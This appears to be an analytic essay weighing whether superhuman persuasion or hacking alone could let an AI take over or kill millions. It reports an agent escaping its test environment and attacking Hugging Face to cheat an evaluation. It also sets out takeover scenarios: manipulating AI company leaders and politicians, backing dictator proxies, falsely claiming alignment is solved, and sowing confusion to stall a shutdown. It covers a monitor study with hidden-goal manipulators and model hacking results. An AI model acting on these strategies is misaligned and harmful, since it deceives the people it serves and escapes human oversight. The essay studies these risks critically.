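Altman's later remarks could be used against his prediction. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." If he meant that superhuman general intelligence had arrived, the interval after the debates would be only about eight months, which is hard to call "well before". But Altman thinks of the singularity as a gradual transformation, so being in it does not mean that AI already exceeds people at everything. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought the singularity had not begun. A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson pointed out that the agent was still pursuing a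 task people had given it and that OpenAI could shut it down.

Altman's prediction is still unsettled for broad persuasion, but it looks less likely to come true than it once did. One reason Linch still rates AI below professionals at real-world persuasion is that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models about as much as other white-collar workers do. Software engineers use them far more, as one would expect in a field where AI matches professionals at many tasks.

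On 7 December 2026, Linch added a note to an argument written mostly before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders in the near future, but now considers this "somewhat less likely" to happen before AI research is fully automated. The change seems to reflect faster progress in AI research, not slower progress in persuasion.

Broad persuasion could come after fully automated AI research but before superhuman general intelligence. However, forecasters who expect automated research in 2027 also think AI could surpass experts at nearly everything within a year of it. On that schedule, broad persuasion would arrive along with many other new abilities and at most a few months before the rest, which is too short a lead to fit Altman's prediction that it would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence.

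## Whether superhuman persuasion would be enough

AI may be late to become superhuman at broad persuasion, but the skill would probably be more useful to a hostile AI than almost any other, since people control nearly everything else it would need. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls influence over a person a "critical juncture" in many other risks, including loss of control over AI.

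Several writers have argued for parts of the case that persuasion would be enough. The whole argument has four premises:

1. AI can become far more persuasive than the best humans.
2. It can reach people who hold power, or a very large number of other people.
3. The people it persuades can do whatever it cannot do itself.
4. Resistance comes too late to stop it.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, defends something close to all four. But it is about a superintelligence, which would also be superhuman at planning, so persuasion may explain only part of what the AI achieves in the post's examples.

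### How far persuasion could exceed the human level

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on how an AI might take over, treats superhuman manipulation as implausible. Marketing and sales are legal and very profitable, so companies have had good reason to learn how to influence people. Yet targeted advertising rarely sells people anything they weren't already close to wanting. Nintil would take the idea more seriously if anyone had found a surprisingly effective technique, but thinks a field that has gone a long time without a breakthrough will probably continue without one.

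The AIs that beat elite debaters did not need a breakthrough to do so. They used facts and arguments, as people do, but supplied far more in the same time.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) explains how persuasion could go much further without psychological tricks. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them the evidence. A persuader who knows what many people want can also arrange deals among them and gain influence from each one, much as a market maker profits from standing ready to buy and sell shares.

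Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job had almost no formal authority. The previous two leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap them, so that more of them got the committees they wanted. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew future favours depended on him.

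An AI could search for deals on a scale no human could manage. The Senate had 96 members at the time, which makes 4,560 possible pairs. A million people make about 500 billion pairs, and there are even more possible deals among three or more people. This is a good reason to think human persuaders are far from the limit.

It is a weaker reason to think that persuasion could be an AI's only exceptional skill. To find good deals, the AI would have to understand people's work, finances and rivalries, and Binder expects this expertise to let it solve many of their problems directly. Johnson also held an office that helped him deliver what he promised. An AI without such an office would have to earn people's trust before they relied on it to enforce a bargain.

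Some human persuaders relied on more than words. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that an AI could simulate a person, test many arguments on the simulation and use whichever worked best. Another replied that the cult leader Charles Manson had controlled his followers through drugs and power games, which involve more than finding the right argument. A third thought an AI could get around this by recruiting someone charismatic. That might work, but the AI would then depend on the loyalty of a person who was good at manipulating others.

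### Getting the right people to listen

Tadepalli doubts that AIs can get people to listen, and the low reply rates to campaign texts support his view. But powerful people increasingly use AI at work, so an AI may not need to approach them as a stranger.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* identifies the leaders of AI companies as the first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and they are proud of what they have built. If a leader became an AI's proxy, the company could distribute spyware through the code its models write, which runs almost everywhere, and could try to influence close to a billion people through its chatbot. One such leader, Elon Musk, predicted in October 2026 that super-persuasive AIs would win over many people and wrote that he "might be one of them", in a post that Tadepalli quotes.

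A company leader still has to deal with a board, employees and the government. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Only about 8 percentage points of that come from routes through the leader of an AI company, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures are partly gut estimates, and they assume that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys the people in charge of it. They therefore don't measure the danger from a leader whom an AI has manipulated, though such a leader would face the same government.

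The AI could approach the government directly. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI tries to turn him against a longtime adviser by telling him that the adviser is undermining him. The politician's chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank publishes a critical report that an AI helped to write, and angry emails arrive from constituents, some of whom don't exist. When the politician asks for the case on the other side, the AI gives him the worst arguments for it. He thinks several sources agree, but they all trace back to the same AI.

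He also has reason to trust the AI, because he once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill and his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. In this account, the AI persuades a politician mainly by giving him better advice than any other adviser has, rather than by making a sales pitch.

Access of this kind is plausible. The post notes that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. But the AI in the story outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely and makes AI research a hundred times as fast. One commenter compared the AI to a technical adviser, and said that human advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field without this being deadly to democracies. The commenter expected much worse only if decision-makers could no longer understand events without the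 AI.

The post's writer replied that the AI would see more and do more than any human adviser, and that it might not need to be very good at persuasion, because people would trust it for being useful and it would control much of what they read. This is a reasonable argument that the AI would be dangerous, but it gives up the claim that one superhuman skill would be enough, since an AI that was mediocre at everything except persuasion could not have predicted the $40 million repair bill.

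### Chatbot-linked delusions

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also cites as evidence "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that develop or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot. According to the post, some people have destroyed their lives for an AI and gained only a feeling of being historically important or intellectually special. The writer thinks that if existing AIs can have this effect, a superintelligence would have no trouble finding "vast hordes" of helpers.

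These cases are evidence that some people are highly susceptible, and that months of flattering conversation can affect people in ways that a 14-minute experiment would miss. They are poor evidence of how often a chatbot is the cause, because some of the people affected might have become deluded anyway. The FAR.AI talk calls the understanding of causal links in reported cases of AI-related harm "still quite immature". The LessWrong writer accepts that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more people.

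The cases also do not show that an AI can choose what people will believe. A chatbot that agrees with whatever someone says can strengthen a delusion without being able to direct that person towards a particular plan. People with delusions may also be unreliable helpers, particularly in a plot that requires secrecy.

People in power may be more or less susceptible to persuasion than others. They have staff and rivals who would notice a sudden change, but they also hear a lot of flattery, and some stop listening to criticism. The reported cases provide little evidence about which effect is larger. Even if powerful people were as susceptible as everyone else, a plan's chances of success would depend heavily on whether it required persuading particular individuals.

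Suppose that a billion people use chatbots and that one in 10,000 could be talked into almost anything. These are invented numbers, but they give the AI 100,000 potential followers. If its plan requires one of 1,000 particular officials, then

chance that at least one official is susceptible = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

A superhumanly persuasive AI could easily find people to post messages, send money or rent a building, but it would probably fail to find anyone who could order a missile launch.

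One commenter on the post described a middle course between recruiting a large following and winning over a head of state. In it, a likeable AI brings together about five talented people, such as engineers and security experts, who trust one another because they all trust the AI. However, the commenter's impression was that people with these skills seldom become attached to chatbots.

### Dictators and proxies

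The post relies mainly on historical evidence to argue that people persuaded by an AI could do whatever else a takeover required. The writer argues that if Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte could take over countries, a superintelligence could too. It would choose several human proxies, help them all seek power, and put more effort into those who made progress. A proxy who became a dictator could order people to build whatever the AI needed, much as Stalin ordered the development of an atomic bomb. AI surveillance would also make it easier to check that subordinates obeyed. The writer expects a superintelligence to have faster options, and uses the dictators only to show that this route is possible.

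One objection is that successful dictators were lucky. Lenin spent years failing until a war gave him his opportunity. The post answers that an AI could also wait for a crisis, or help cause one. It adds that conscious ambition on this scale is rare, but much less so among dictators, which suggests that their own efforts contributed to their success.

That inference is sound, but it shows less than it seems to. By Bayes' theorem,

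P(dictator | ambition) = P(dictator) × P(ambition | dictator) / P(ambition)

Suppose that one person in 100 million becomes a dictator, that one in 1,000 has the necessary ambition, and that every dictator has it. An ambitious person is then 1,000 times as likely as the average person to become a dictator, but the chance is still only one in 100,000. Among 1,000 ambitious proxies, the chance that at least one would become a dictator without the AI's help is about 1%. To make a dictator likely, the AI's help would have to improve those odds enormously, and the careers of dictators who had no such help can't show whether it would.

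It is also doubtful how much of the dictators' success came from persuasion. Hitler ought to be the best example, since he is notorious for his speeches. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) uses data on those speeches to estimate how they affected the Nazi vote in national elections between 1927 and 1933. The effect was negligible, according to a summary by the University of Konstanz. The exception was the presidential run-off of 1932, when Hitler gained one or two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies, according to IFLScience. He still lost the run-off, after a campaign that lasted only a month and in which his 84-year-old opponent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances.

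The Nazis also used radio for propaganda, but controlling it seems to have mattered more than using it skillfully. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) compares areas with and without access to radio. While the democratic government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. The effect reversed only after Hitler became chancellor and the stations began to broadcast in his favor. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues also found that the regime's antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been high, and backfired where it had been low.

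The other dictators relied even more obviously on force and organisation. Bonaparte and Lenin took power with the help of armed men, and Stalin rose through his control of appointments in the Communist Party. Hitler had a party with hundreds of thousands of stormtroopers, in a country with mass unemployment and resentment over a lost war.

Persuading a few people did play a part at the end. In January 1933 Franz von Papen and others talked Hindenburg into making Hitler chancellor, because they thought they could control him. This is better evidence for the argument than the rallies are, since an AI might also need to convince only one powerful person. But Papen would not have done this if the Nazis hadn't already been the largest party in parliament.

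Linch describes how persuading a few people could also be enough if it changed what they expect of one another. A general who thinks the other generals support a coup has a reason to join it, and if they all think so, the coup may succeed. An AI that advised every general privately could create this belief without changing anyone's political views. But it would have to keep the generals from comparing what it had told them, and it would need a candidate they found believable as a leader.

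Nintil raises a different problem with the Hitler example. Hitler's programme came from the same sense of national humiliation that brought him his followers. No amount of persuasion would have made Germans of the time adopt paperclip production as their only goal. Nintil makes a similar point about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement with an anonymous founder. It grew because particular ideas suited particular circumstances, and even a superintelligence probably could not have predicted their effect.

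An AI could avoid the problem by hiding its own goal and supporting a proxy whose programme was already popular. In return, it would ask only for computers, factories and protection. But the proxy would then be a dictator with his own ambitions, who had come to power by outmanoeuvring allies and could have the AI switched off. The AI would have to be persuasive enough to control him for as long as it needed him.

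### A persuader that cannot run an economy

A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* raised a hard case for its argument: an AI that is superhuman at persuasion but can't solve the problems of robotics or do the most advanced mathematics, and so can't keep civilisation running without people. The reader asked what such an AI would do with its power, and how the result would differ from a chief executive persuading people to live by his values.

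Another reader answered that the AI would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AIs do what people intend. It would then speed up the deployment of robots that could run civilisation by themselves, and take over once it no longer needed people. The reader added that, apart from the takeover, this is probably what would happen if researchers really had solved alignment.

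The plan is more plausible because companies already want to build robots, so the AI would be encouraging something popular. But this also makes persuasion less important, because if people would build the robots anyway, the AI contributes only false reassurance.

The plan also has a technical difficulty. Persuasion can direct money and engineers towards robotics, but it can't make a design work. Nintil doubts that an AI could produce good robots without trial and error and experts on the ground. Even if the engineers succeeded, the robots would need AI able to run mines, power stations and chip factories. That AI would be far more capable than the persuader in most respects, and it might not share the persuader's goals. To make the new AI obedient, the persuader would have to solve the alignment problem, which it had pretended was already solved, or talk the engineers into giving it control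 of the new AI.

It would also have to keep its secret for years. If the chance of exposure were 10% a year, its chance of keeping the secret for ten years would be only 35% (0.9¹⁰). At 20% a year, it would be 11%. A superhuman liar might do much better, but the robots' engineers would examine the machines as well as listen to arguments, and they might find something the AI could not explain away.

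An AI could cause some catastrophes without becoming independent of people. One that didn't care about its own survival could try to start a war between nuclear powers, since it wouldn't need anyone to run the power stations afterwards. An AI could also rule through people indefinitely. The result might look much like a chief executive having imposed his values on everyone. The main difference is that executives die, while an AI could remain in place for as long as people maintained its computers. Permanent rule of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, but the AI would have to keep persuading each new generation of the people it depended on.

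### Rivals, warnings and late resistance

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers an opponent who described politics as an "efficient market for power". The opponent argued that many people want power, so anyone who finds an easy way to get it soon attracts competitors, and that people also notice strange events and push back. The post replies that this market has often failed during crises, and that several dictators held power until they died.

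One of the post's readers expected that if everyone had a persuasive AI, more people would compete for influence, which would spread power more evenly. Binder partly agrees, because competing market makers have to accept smaller cuts, and a "guardian-angel" AI could compare their offers on a person's behalf. But an AI that was slightly better at finding deals would gain money and information, which would help it find even better ones, so a small lead might grow until one AI dominated.

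Resistance could fail even if everybody saw the danger. In Binder's account, each person benefits from dealing with the AI but would prefer that it not become so powerful. Anyone who refuses a deal loses all its benefits and makes almost no difference to the AI's power. Governments solve ordinary collective action problems like this with taxes and antitrust laws, but this one is more dangerous because legislators would be among the people receiving offers.

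Competing AIs may also contradict one another. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* considers what a politician would do if one AI accused another of lying. He might distrust all AIs, pick a favourite, set up a procedure for resolving disagreements, or dismiss the matter as a mistake. The post warns that officials who became distrustful could work more slowly and lose out to those who did not. A rival AI also might not want to expose the lie, or might not be in a position to see it. The post therefore recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can check one another, and not letting all of a government's copies of one AI share a large memory.

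Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) ran the one useful test so far of a second AI as a defence, in *LLM Wardens*. Each of 120 people made four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent use, which business strategy to recommend and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a poor fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything.

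People made the choice the manipulative AI was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator (Gemini 2.5 Flash against Gemini 3 Flash), so a defender may not need an AI as capable as the attacker's. The warden helped least with hiring, where the reduction of 19 percentage points was not statistically significant. When the other AI was honest, the warden's false alarms made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice.

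Wachowiak and colleagues then ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which another model took the human's place. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Even wardens much weaker than the manipulator reduced it by 21.2 percentage points on average.

These results count against the idea that people would be helpless, but the manipulator was not shown to be superhuman and had only 9 to 11 turns. A far better persuader might mislead the warden too. It could also spend months convincing people that the warnings were false alarms, which would be easier because some of them are. A warden can also protect only people who have one and trust whoever runs it.

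*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano said that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, it could spread confusion about what was happening, leaving the public unsure whether the AI was out of control or a government or technology company was abusing its power.

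This makes the fourth premise more plausible, because an AI could delay a response by keeping people arguing, even if it never won the argument. But delay helps the AI only if its position improves in the meantime. A persuader that was steadily gaining computers or followers would benefit from another month of confusion. One that still depended on people to run its data centre might be shut down during that month, because someone who was unsure what was happening could still cut the power.

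### Harm without a takeover

Linch argues that persuasive AI could be catastrophic even if no AI took over, and even if it only equalled the best human persuaders. People with false beliefs might handle the arrival of superhuman AI badly. For instance, they might remove a dangerous system's restrictions because they thought it was safe.

This version of the argument avoids most of the difficulties about dictators and robots. The AI doesn't have to control anyone for long, and it may not have a plan at all. On the other hand, a false belief doesn't kill ten million people by itself. It has to affect an important decision during a crisis that could have gone either way:

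added risk = chance of a crisis × increase in the chance that it ends in catastrophe

If there were a 10% chance of such a crisis, and a widespread false belief raised the chance of it becoming catastrophic from 20% to 30%, the belief would add one percentage point to the total risk. These numbers are invented, but the added risk depends on how likely a crisis is, so the effect could be important in a dangerous period and almost irrelevant in a safe one. Because the persuader is worsening a separate danger, such as a war, a pandemic or a different AI, the case fits a looser version of the single-skill claim, in which something else causes the emergency.

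AI can mislead officials without being persuasive. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* mentions a British case in which police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit by the team to Britain that never happened. An AI had invented the visit, and the local police chief resigned over the affair. The AI was not trying to get anyone banned, and the police believed the claim because they did not check it. Other people found the error by checking public records. A claim about what a foreign army was about to do would be much harder to check in time.

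Linch also worries that AI could entrench preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection. This could make the future much worse without killing anyone. It would also be hard to recognise, because people would defend AI-shaped preferences as their own, and because other people already influence everyone's preferences.

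## Whether superhuman hacking would be enough

An AI with superhuman hacking ability might do great damage without persuading anyone, because computers help run power stations, hospitals, banks and armies. Unlike an AI that relies on persuasion, it would not need people to act for it, who can change their minds. It could send commands directly to computers, which execute any command that passes their security checks.

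### What AI can already break into

Much of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover from failures without human help, whereas simpler tests measure one hacking skill at a time.

One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

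AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not do so in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the simulated network in every completed run.

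| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Shah (2026) reported the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault.

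Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains several limits of the test:

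- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. The test therefore could not show whether the models would avoid detection or cause real damage on a live network.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.
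- The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through.

The foothold matters most for judging whether an AI could get into a network from outside. The missing security team matters more for judging the risk of catastrophe, because an attacker planning to strike many targets at once would probably have to stay hidden in some of them for a while. The safeguards matter less in the long run, since someone who steals a model or downloads an equally good open one can remove them. They also don't always work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards.

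These models probably aren't superhuman hackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some journalists contrasted this with the five months AISI spent building the range, but that doesn't show how long human experts would take to complete it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. The AI is much cheaper than an expert team and probably faster at many tasks, but it isn't clearly better than the best teams.

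OpenAI nevertheless puts both Astra models in the "Critical" category, its highest for cyber risk. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model qualifies if it can independently develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating.

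The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, responded on the day of AISI's announcement. The title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* sums up its position, but according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It did consider it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that neglect basic security, though defenders would probably be able to detect the attacks. It told organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and install security fixes within hours. It also expects freely downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027.

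### From access to catastrophe

The argument that hacking could cause a catastrophe is mainly about scale. Software runs most of the systems people depend on, and many machines run the same software, so a single flaw can expose millions of them. A human team has to choose between attacking a few targets carefully and releasing a program that attacks everything crudely. Thousands of copies of an AI could each adapt to a different target. At $168 per attack, the typical cost of solving Zero Energy, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attacks. If all of them succeeded on the same day, the victims could not help one another as they do in ordinary emergencies.

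In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, tested part of this argument. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a web server. Popular AI (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that the flaws had gone unfixed for years and that AI had helped researchers turn them into working attacks. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, but Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October.

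By 26 October, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, though many people had expected a disaster. Monitors run by a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but these were on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were behind an attack on a European government agency.

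On 28 October, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. A week later, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, Ferreira (2026) described the attacks as ravaging servers. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports unless the attacks had spread quickly in between. By December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

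The case shows that an attacker who finds a flaw on millions of machines cannot necessarily take over all of them, because an attack that works on one configuration may fail on another. But it is weak evidence against the single-skill claim. The security company Trail of Bits said it had developed an attack that worked reliably on ordinary configurations, which it kept private. A superhuman hacker might have found the same attack first and used it.

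Most of the disruption on 21 October came from website operators who shut down their own sites as a precaution. Disconnecting a machine is disruptive, but it stops a remote attacker, however skilled. It is much less useful for protecting a service that people cannot do without, or against malicious code already on the machine.

### What scholars of cyberwar expected

Political scientists have long doubted that hacking alone can achieve what war does. *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (Rid, 2012) argued that no cyberattack had been an act of war, because an act of war must be violent, political and a means to an end. It classed politically motivated cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) argued that the damage from cyberattacks is usually temporary, so attackers gain little of lasting value unless they also use physical force.

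Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, studied Russian operations against Ukraine and found that hackers have to trade off speed, intensity of effects, and control. An attack prepared in a hurry tends to do little damage or to spread out of control. Lindsay similarly argued, based on Stuxnet, that complexity helps the defence.

AI weakens some of these arguments more than others. Much of the delay in Maschmeyer's account comes from studying a target and preparing tools for it, and on Zero Energy the AI did both within hours. Gartzke's argument is about what happens after the break-in, so better hacking affects it less. But he was thinking about states that want to gain something from the damage. Someone who only wants to kill people doesn't need that gain, though the damage still has to last long enough to kill them.

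### Power, water and payments

Hackers have already caused blackouts. In December 2015, attackers widely linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within about six hours, largely by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

This attack illustrates three of the usual objections to the infrastructure route. The first is that an attacker can't reach every system, because some equipment isn't connected to the internet. This separation makes attacks harder but doesn't always prevent them. Stuxnet, for example, infected isolated systems at Natanz. Many industrial systems also exchange data with office networks, which hackers can reach.

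The second objection is that physical damage requires knowledge of engineering as well as computers. The April version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but only because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before it reached the industrial part. The newer version became the first model to succeed in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A general-purpose AI can therefore sometimes handle a simulated industrial system. An AI that knew only about software would have more trouble. A national grid also has thousands of sites with different equipment and operators. Running many copies would help an AI study them all, but it would then be using knowledge of power engineering, which is a second skill.

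The third objection, that people restore services, matters most for the death toll. A short blackout kills few people. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Long blackouts are much worse. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some residents had no electricity for almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months in a population of some 3.3 million, which is about 0.09%. At that rate, a disaster would have to affect

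10 million ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 11 billion people

to kill ten million, and the world has fewer people than that.

The comparison could overstate or understate the death toll. The storm caused some of the deaths in Puerto Rico through floods and damaged roads. But the island also received food, fuel and repair crews from outside, which a whole continent without power might not. Peter Pry, who had worked for a congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress in 2015 that a year-long national blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse. That is about a thousand times the rate in Puerto Rico. No such blackout has happened, and Pry's figure looks like a worst case, but a 3% death rate in the United States would be enough for ten million deaths.

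The disagreement is mostly about whether food, water and medicine would keep arriving. To stop them for months, an attacker would have to destroy equipment faster than people could replace it, or keep breaking back in during repairs. A superhuman hacker might be able to keep breaking back in for a while. Engineers would respond by disconnecting equipment from computer networks and running what they could by hand, at reduced capacity. It is uncertain how much of a modern grid they could run this way, and the amount may be shrinking as utilities automate.

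Water is harder to attack on a national scale, because it comes from thousands of local systems that differ from one another. Payments are more centralised. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major financial payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. But people can trade for some time without working banks. A strike closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months in 1970, and people kept the economy going with cash and cheques that nobody could clear. They often knew the people whose cheques they accepted, which would be less common in a large city today. Still, a government facing mass hunger could order shops to hand out food on credit, as long as lorries could deliver it.

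### Ten million machines

A simple example helps to separate economic loss from mass death. Suppose an attack disables ten million computers, and each costs its owner $200 a day for ten days. The loss is

10,000,000 machines × $200 a day × 10 days = $20 billion

The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion, according to a White House estimate. The loss in the Lloyd's scenario is 175 times the loss in the example. All these estimates are older than the AI models that solved Zero Energy, so they may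 understate how many targets one attacker could now hit.

The same attack would need to cause an average of one death per machine to kill ten million people. Known death tolls from hacking are far lower. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients in the public Medicare programme from 2016 to 2021. The true total was higher, because the study counted only Medicare patients, but it would have to be more than 100,000 times the estimate to reach ten million.

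Making the attack ten times as large would multiply the cost by about ten, but the number of deaths would depend on conditions that the calculation leaves out. The machines would have to control something people can't live without, such as clean water or food supplies. The failure would have to outlast stored supplies and backup generators, and staff would have to be unable to work around it by hand. It would also have to cover such a wide area that unaffected places couldn't send enough help. Ten million office computers meet none of these conditions. A few thousand industrial controllers might meet the first, but an attacker would still have to bring about the rest.

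### Weapons and warning systems

A hacker could also try to misuse existing weapons, which have often been poorly secured. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office reported that testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they examined that were under development between 2012 and 2017. In one case, a two-person team got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day.

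Conventional weapons would rarely kill ten million people, so the main concern is nuclear war. Launching a nuclear missile by hacking would be extremely difficult if the controls are isolated and several people have to take part. Deceiving those people might be easier. In November 1979, computers at the American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes.

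A superhuman hacker might also try to falsify the satellite and radar data. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), published by the think tank Chatham House, warns that manipulated data could make leaders less certain about what is happening in a crisis. Losing communications could also be dangerous if a government took it for the first stage of an attack.

This route requires the least from the attacker relative to the harm, since states have already built the arsenals and made plans to use them within minutes. It also avoids the problem of restoration, because nobody can undo a nuclear strike. But besides breaking in, the hacker has to know what a convincing attack looks like, keep several separate sources consistent, and choose a moment when leaders are ready to believe the worst. That requires some strategic judgement and an ability to predict how people will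 react, which are separate skills from finding flaws in software.

Even a successful deception only gives leaders a reason to launch, and in 1979 they waited. The added danger depends on how likely a crisis already is, as it does with false beliefs spread by a persuasive AI. Outsiders can't estimate this danger well, because governments keep the details of these systems secret. Governments may not know how well their defences would hold up either, since they have never faced a superhuman hacker.

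### Stealing money and AI models

Theft is hackers' most successful route. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that the FBI held North Korean hackers responsible. Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

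The theft is a poor example of one skill being enough. The hackers deceived people as well as computers, had time to prepare, and apparently had a state behind them. It is also unclear how much AI helped. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was Binance's hijacked AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the same people might have managed a similar theft without AI, so the case does not meet the condition for the assisted reading.

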